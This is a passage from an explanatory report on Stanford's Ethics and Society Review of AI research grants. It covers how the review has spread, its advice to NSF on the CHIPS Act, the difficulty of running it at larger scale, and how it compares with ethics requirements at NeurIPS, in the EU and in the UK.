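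The ESR's experience with such requests led Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues to write recommendations for biomedical researchers in *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (2024). Magnus co-led the paper, and Waeiss had also worked on the first-year evaluation. The group worked through three examples, according to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025). Someone could use drug discovery software to make weapons. Synthetic data, which researchers generate to protect patients' privacy, could produce fake or misleading findings. Sensors that monitor patients' health could be used for surveillance, much as the panel had feared with Billington's buildings.

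The group recommends that researchers build safeguards into their models, for example by restricting access, auditing the underlying data for bias and making it possible to see how a model works. It wants them to repeat this and consult others throughout a project. It also proposes procedures for stopping a project when the risks outweigh the benefits, which the ESR cannot do.

Magnus said that researchers had been asking the ESR how to prevent misuse and "had no idea of what to do". The framework was a first answer that the ESR could now give to HAI projects that raised the same problem. Panelists could use it to ask a team like the stress researchers to restrict access instead of promising to write about privacy, though the ESR's team has not reported how often panelists do this or whether researchers agree.

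## Has the model spread, and how does it compare with similar requirements?

HAI is still the only funder that the ESR's team names as a partner. The founders mention "participating programs" on Stanford's page about the ESR but identify only HAI. Their 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF) also draws only on HAI's grant rounds.

HAI itself does not ask for the ESR in every call. In 2026 it offered grants for research on AI and geopolitics with the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. HAI asked applicants for a short statement on the ethical dilemmas their work addresses and its possible ethical implications, but did not mention the ESR, a faculty panel or any delay in releasing the money. The larger grants are worth up to $100,000, more than an ordinary seed grant. HAI's examples of suitable projects include using AI to monitor sanctions evasion, terrorist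 threats and illicit nuclear activities. A government could turn such tools on its own citizens, much the same risk that the ESR panel raised about the stress sensors.

By 2023 other programs and schools at Stanford were exploring the ESR process, according to the Stanford Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation*. The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, reported that some researchers had asked the ESR to look at projects outside the grant process. It also reported that Quinn Waeiss, who had helped to run the ESR, began expanding it into other areas of engineering and put a mock review into a course on designing AI. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), which coordinates the ESR, thanked the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for supporting the ESR's expansion in *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022).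 None of these accounts names a second program that made the ESR a condition of funding.

The Stanford Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub also wrote that "several major tech companies" were using the ESR as a model. It did not name them or explain which parts they had copied, so this remains Stanford's own claim. Interviews with 25 researchers from different companies give some reason for doubt. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) found that these researchers lacked adequate support for assessing how their work could affect society, and that their employers put innovation and speed first. A few companies could still have borrowed the ESR's form or questions.

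The Hub added that the European Commission's Ethics Service was working with Stanford to learn about the process. The European Union was already reviewing the ethics of its grants before the ESR existed, so its system did not originate with the ESR.

CASBS also brought the founders together with people from Microsoft Research, Harvard, the University of Washington and several foundations. According to CASBS's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*, the group strongly recommended trying new institutions and evaluating them rigorously, and gave the ESR as an example of such evaluation. Nobody there promised to run an ESR. No full copy is known outside Stanford, though a university could run one without announcing it.

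### The advice to the National Science Foundation

The ESR model's best chance to spread came from section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, in which Congress gave NSF 24 months to require applicants to include ethical and societal considerations in their proposals, where these apply. Applicants may describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society" and how they could reduce them, or simply assert that no such implications are apparent. NSF's director must evaluate what applicants write but decides how much it counts. Congress also told NSF to explain what "readily foreseeable" means and to encourage grant holders to update their assessments in their annual reports.

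The deadline passed in August 2024. Later that month, NSF (2024) asked the public how it could bring these considerations into merit review.

The ESR's team replied in November with a letter, published by Stanford HAI, that proposed a smaller change than setting up an ESR at NSF. NSF applicants must already write about their project's "broader impacts", meaning its potential to benefit society. The team suggested that NSF also ask there about potential harm, and turn its example benefits into example harms. An applicant might then consider whether a project could damage people's wellbeing, push marginalized groups out of science or lower trust in it. Reviewers would judge how much harm the project could do, whether its plan includes a way to evaluate harm, and whether the researchers are qualified to assess and reduce it. The team thought that adding one or two people with the right expertise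 to an existing review panel might take less time than creating a separate process.

A system in which NSF reviewers weigh harm when deciding which projects to fund would be easier to run than the ESR, but it would lose much of what makes the ESR unusual. The HAI panel was designed to coach researchers whose projects HAI already wanted to fund. At NSF, the judgment about harm would affect who gets the money, which is close to the weighted score that one engineer feared in the first-year interviews. Applicants would also not be guaranteed a conversation to help them improve their plans.

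FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, gave NSF the opposite advice. It wanted NSF to assess these risks outside merit review because the panels may lack the expertise (Seger 2024, *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*).

More than two years after the deadline, NSF appears not to have carried out the section, and it has archived its request for ideas. It did implement a different section of the same act, which restricts funding for universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes, in a supplement to its proposal guide that took effect in December 2025. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) then announced a draft that would replace the guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), a summary written for FASEB, lists the main changes, which cover publication costs, research security, the termination of grants and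 much else, but it lists no requirement to describe risks to society. The University of California (2026) compared the draft with the current rules and objected to several changes in merit review, but it didn't mention such a requirement either. The comment period closed on August 24, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026).

NSF's governing board has meanwhile moved away from the ESR team's advice. The National Science Board (2025) recommended renaming the broader impacts criterion "Societal Benefits", and was still presenting the idea to researchers and others in February 2026. An applicant who reads that heading is even less likely to write about harm. The criterion also seems an awkward place to put a new question, judging by the board's survey of NSF staff. In that survey, 96% thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but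 only 53% thought so about broader impacts, and 61% gave intellectual merit more weight.

NSF also has fewer people to do the work. Its *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff, gives its "reduced workforce" as one reason for streamlining review. NSF cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* from COSSA, an association that represents the social sciences in Washington. The ESR's team, by contrast, had asked for more reviewers.

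### What would happen at a larger scale

Even without an NSF rule, the founders wanted the ESR to grow, and they knew that faculty time would limit it. In the interview published by Stanford University, Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is one thing and it is "quite another to do 400 or 4,000". With two readers for each proposal and a panel of nine, as in 2021–22, each member would read about nine of the first year's 41 proposals. Each would read about 89 if there were 400 proposals, and almost 900 if there were 4,000. A national funder would have even more proposals to review. The University of California alone submitted 2,742 proposals to NSF in the 2025 fiscal year and won 994 awards.

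Magnus hoped that better guidance would let researchers do more of the thinking themselves. Levi said the founders were looking for ways to staff the panels without demanding too much of the faculty.

One possibility is triage, in which trained staff clear the simple proposals and send only the others to professors. This could save a lot of time, because 25 of the 41 proposals in the first year needed no reply. But staff would have to recognize a risky project from a statement that may leave out the risk. The faculty panel often noticed risks that the researchers had missed, and staff might miss them in a quick first reading.

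The European Union shows that a funder can review the ethics of thousands of proposals. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers two large programs within Horizon 2020, the EU's research program for 2014 to 2020, which together had 8,482 proposals in line for funding over four years. At the European Research Council, one of the two programs, if a proposal raises no immediate ethics issue, staff first decide whether it needs a full screening. At least two outside experts do the screening, and only serious or complex cases go on to a longer assessment. The EU has an easier job than the ESR, however, because much of its checklist covers things staff can recognize from the research plan, such as personal data, animals and human tissue. Sorting proposals by what a company might do with the results ten years later is harder.

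Another problem is that researchers can avoid the ESR while few funders have similar requirements. Someone at Stanford who dislikes it can apply to a funder that asks for less, and for some topics the HAI-Hoover grants are an alternative within HAI. Those who avoid the review may well be the researchers its founders most wanted to reach.

Some critics say that the ESR threatens academic freedom. Its founders reply that it controls only some grants, so researchers who object can still look for other funding. This is a good reply for a seed grant of $75,000, but it gets weaker as more funders adopt the model, because researchers turned down by an ethics panel have fewer other places to apply. If NSF adopted it, scientists in fields with few private sponsors could have nowhere else to go. A widespread ESR would therefore need other protections, such as published standards and a right of appeal.

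Standards are hard to publish when a field has not agreed on them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a paper on internet censorship submitted in 2015 to SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test which websites were accessible. After long debates, the program committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical problems. A funding panel without agreed standards would have to decide whether such a study could go ahead at all.

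Political interference is a further concern at a government agency. Under NSF's 2026 draft, an "NSF leadership official" would have to approve funding recommendations, and the University of California objected that NSF had not defined this person's role or criteria. If NSF also judged proposals on their potential to harm society, the official could use that criterion to block research for political reasons. Section 10343 offers little protection against this because it lets the director decide how much weight to give these considerations.

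### How other requirements work

Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders ask about a project's impact early but focus mostly on benefits, while NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked about harm only after the research was finished. The ESR asks about harm early, at the funding stage. The table compares it with NeurIPS's original rule, the EU's ethics appraisal under Horizon 2020, NSF's broader impacts criterion and a British trial with applicants for nanoscience grants.

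| Requirement | When it applies | Who must take part | Does anyone reply? | What happens if the answer is poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | After merit review, before HAI releases the money | Applicants to programs that require it | Yes, the panel comments on every statement | The panel asks for more and can advise against funding, but HAI decides |
| NeurIPS, 2020 | When authors submit a finished paper | All authors, though very theoretical papers could declare it not applicable | Reviewers check the statement and can flag ethical concerns | The statement alone cannot sink a paper, but ethical concerns can |
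| EU ethics appraisal | Usually after scientific evaluation | All applicants fill in a checklist, and the EU reviews those in line for funding | Yes, in a report on the proposal | The EU sets conditions, and very rarely rejects the project |
| NSF broader impacts | During merit review | All applicants | Reviewers assess it with the rest of the proposal | It counts against the proposal |
| UK trial | With the grant application | Applicants for certain nanoscience grants | No reply reported | No penalty reported |

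NeurIPS can reject a paper for ethical reasons, which the ESR panel cannot do with a grant. In 2020, reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, and the 13 with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Deng and colleagues report that the organizers relaxed the statement requirement in 2021 to give authors more guidance and flexibility. A question about negative impact became part of a longer checklist on responsible research. Other major AI conferences, including ICML and CVPR, have introduced similar requirements.

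The EU's system is the closest to the ESR, since its experts reply to applicants and can attach conditions to a grant. Buljan and colleagues found that 58% of the proposals in line for funding received only conditional clearance. The EU can also set a later date by which researchers must prove they have met a condition. More than 99% of the conditions for individual fellowships and training networks fell due after the grant agreement. Only 26% did at the European Research Council, so most conditions there had to be met before researchers received the money, as at Stanford. The EU required projects to appoint an independent ethics adviser in 9% of cases, a requirement with no equivalent in the ESR.

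At UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, reviewers consider whether a proposal deals adequately with ethical issues and can reject it if they disagree with its approach, according to *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) from UIDP, a membership group for universities and companies. The funder dropped a separate statement called "Pathways to Impact" because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. The ESR's statement could also end up separate from the project, though its template tries to prevent this by making applicants tie each risk to a decision about their research design.

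### How good are the answers?

The UK trial shows what can happen when a funder asks about risks but offers little help. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council told applicants to list any environmental, health, societal or other impacts of their innovation, and any ethical concerns. Prunkl and colleagues report that very few applicants mentioned the environment and none mentioned future impacts on society. Most wrote about fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Stanford's first applicants did better, though many also raised issues that belong with an IRB.

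The British applicants who dealt with larger impacts had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects. Most AI teams don't have such people. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used a classifier to search about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 for sentences about ethical values or social concerns. On average, these made up 20.9% of the sentences examined in papers by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, and 7.8% in papers by teams of only computer scientists. But teams of only computer scientists wrote 71.2% of all such sentences in 2024, up from 49% in 2014. The classifier counted hopeful passages about healthcare as well as warnings, so these figures don't show that mixed teams are better at finding risks. They do suggest that many AI researchers will discuss their work's effects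 on society without a social scientist, unless a panel like Stanford's supplies one.

Outside experts find more ethics issues than applicants do. Among the EU proposals that received conditional clearance, applicants identified 8,002 issues and experts identified 18,283. In the physical sciences and engineering, experts found more than three times as many as applicants. These figures overstate how much applicants miss, because Buljan and colleagues left out the 42% of proposals that had no ethics issues or had already dealt with them properly. Many of the issues were also ones an IRB would handle. Still, people who fill in a checklist about their own project seem to miss many issues, just as the ESR panel found that applicants missed risks to society.

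Researchers may deliberately leave some things out of their conference impact statements. Markus and colleagues summarize several studies of these statements, which found that authors often opt out or write very little, and tend to stress benefits over harms. They suggest that authors may be thinking of how peer reviewers will react. Describing a serious danger gives a reviewer a reason to object and doesn't benefit the author.

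The original ESR reduced this problem because HAI had already judged the research worth funding. A candid applicant risked a week or two of correspondence, and the panel was more likely to be troubled by a risk the applicant had left out. NSF applicants would have more to lose by being candid if reviewers scored potential harm. HAI applicants could now face the same problem, because the ESR's recommendations have become a selection criterion.
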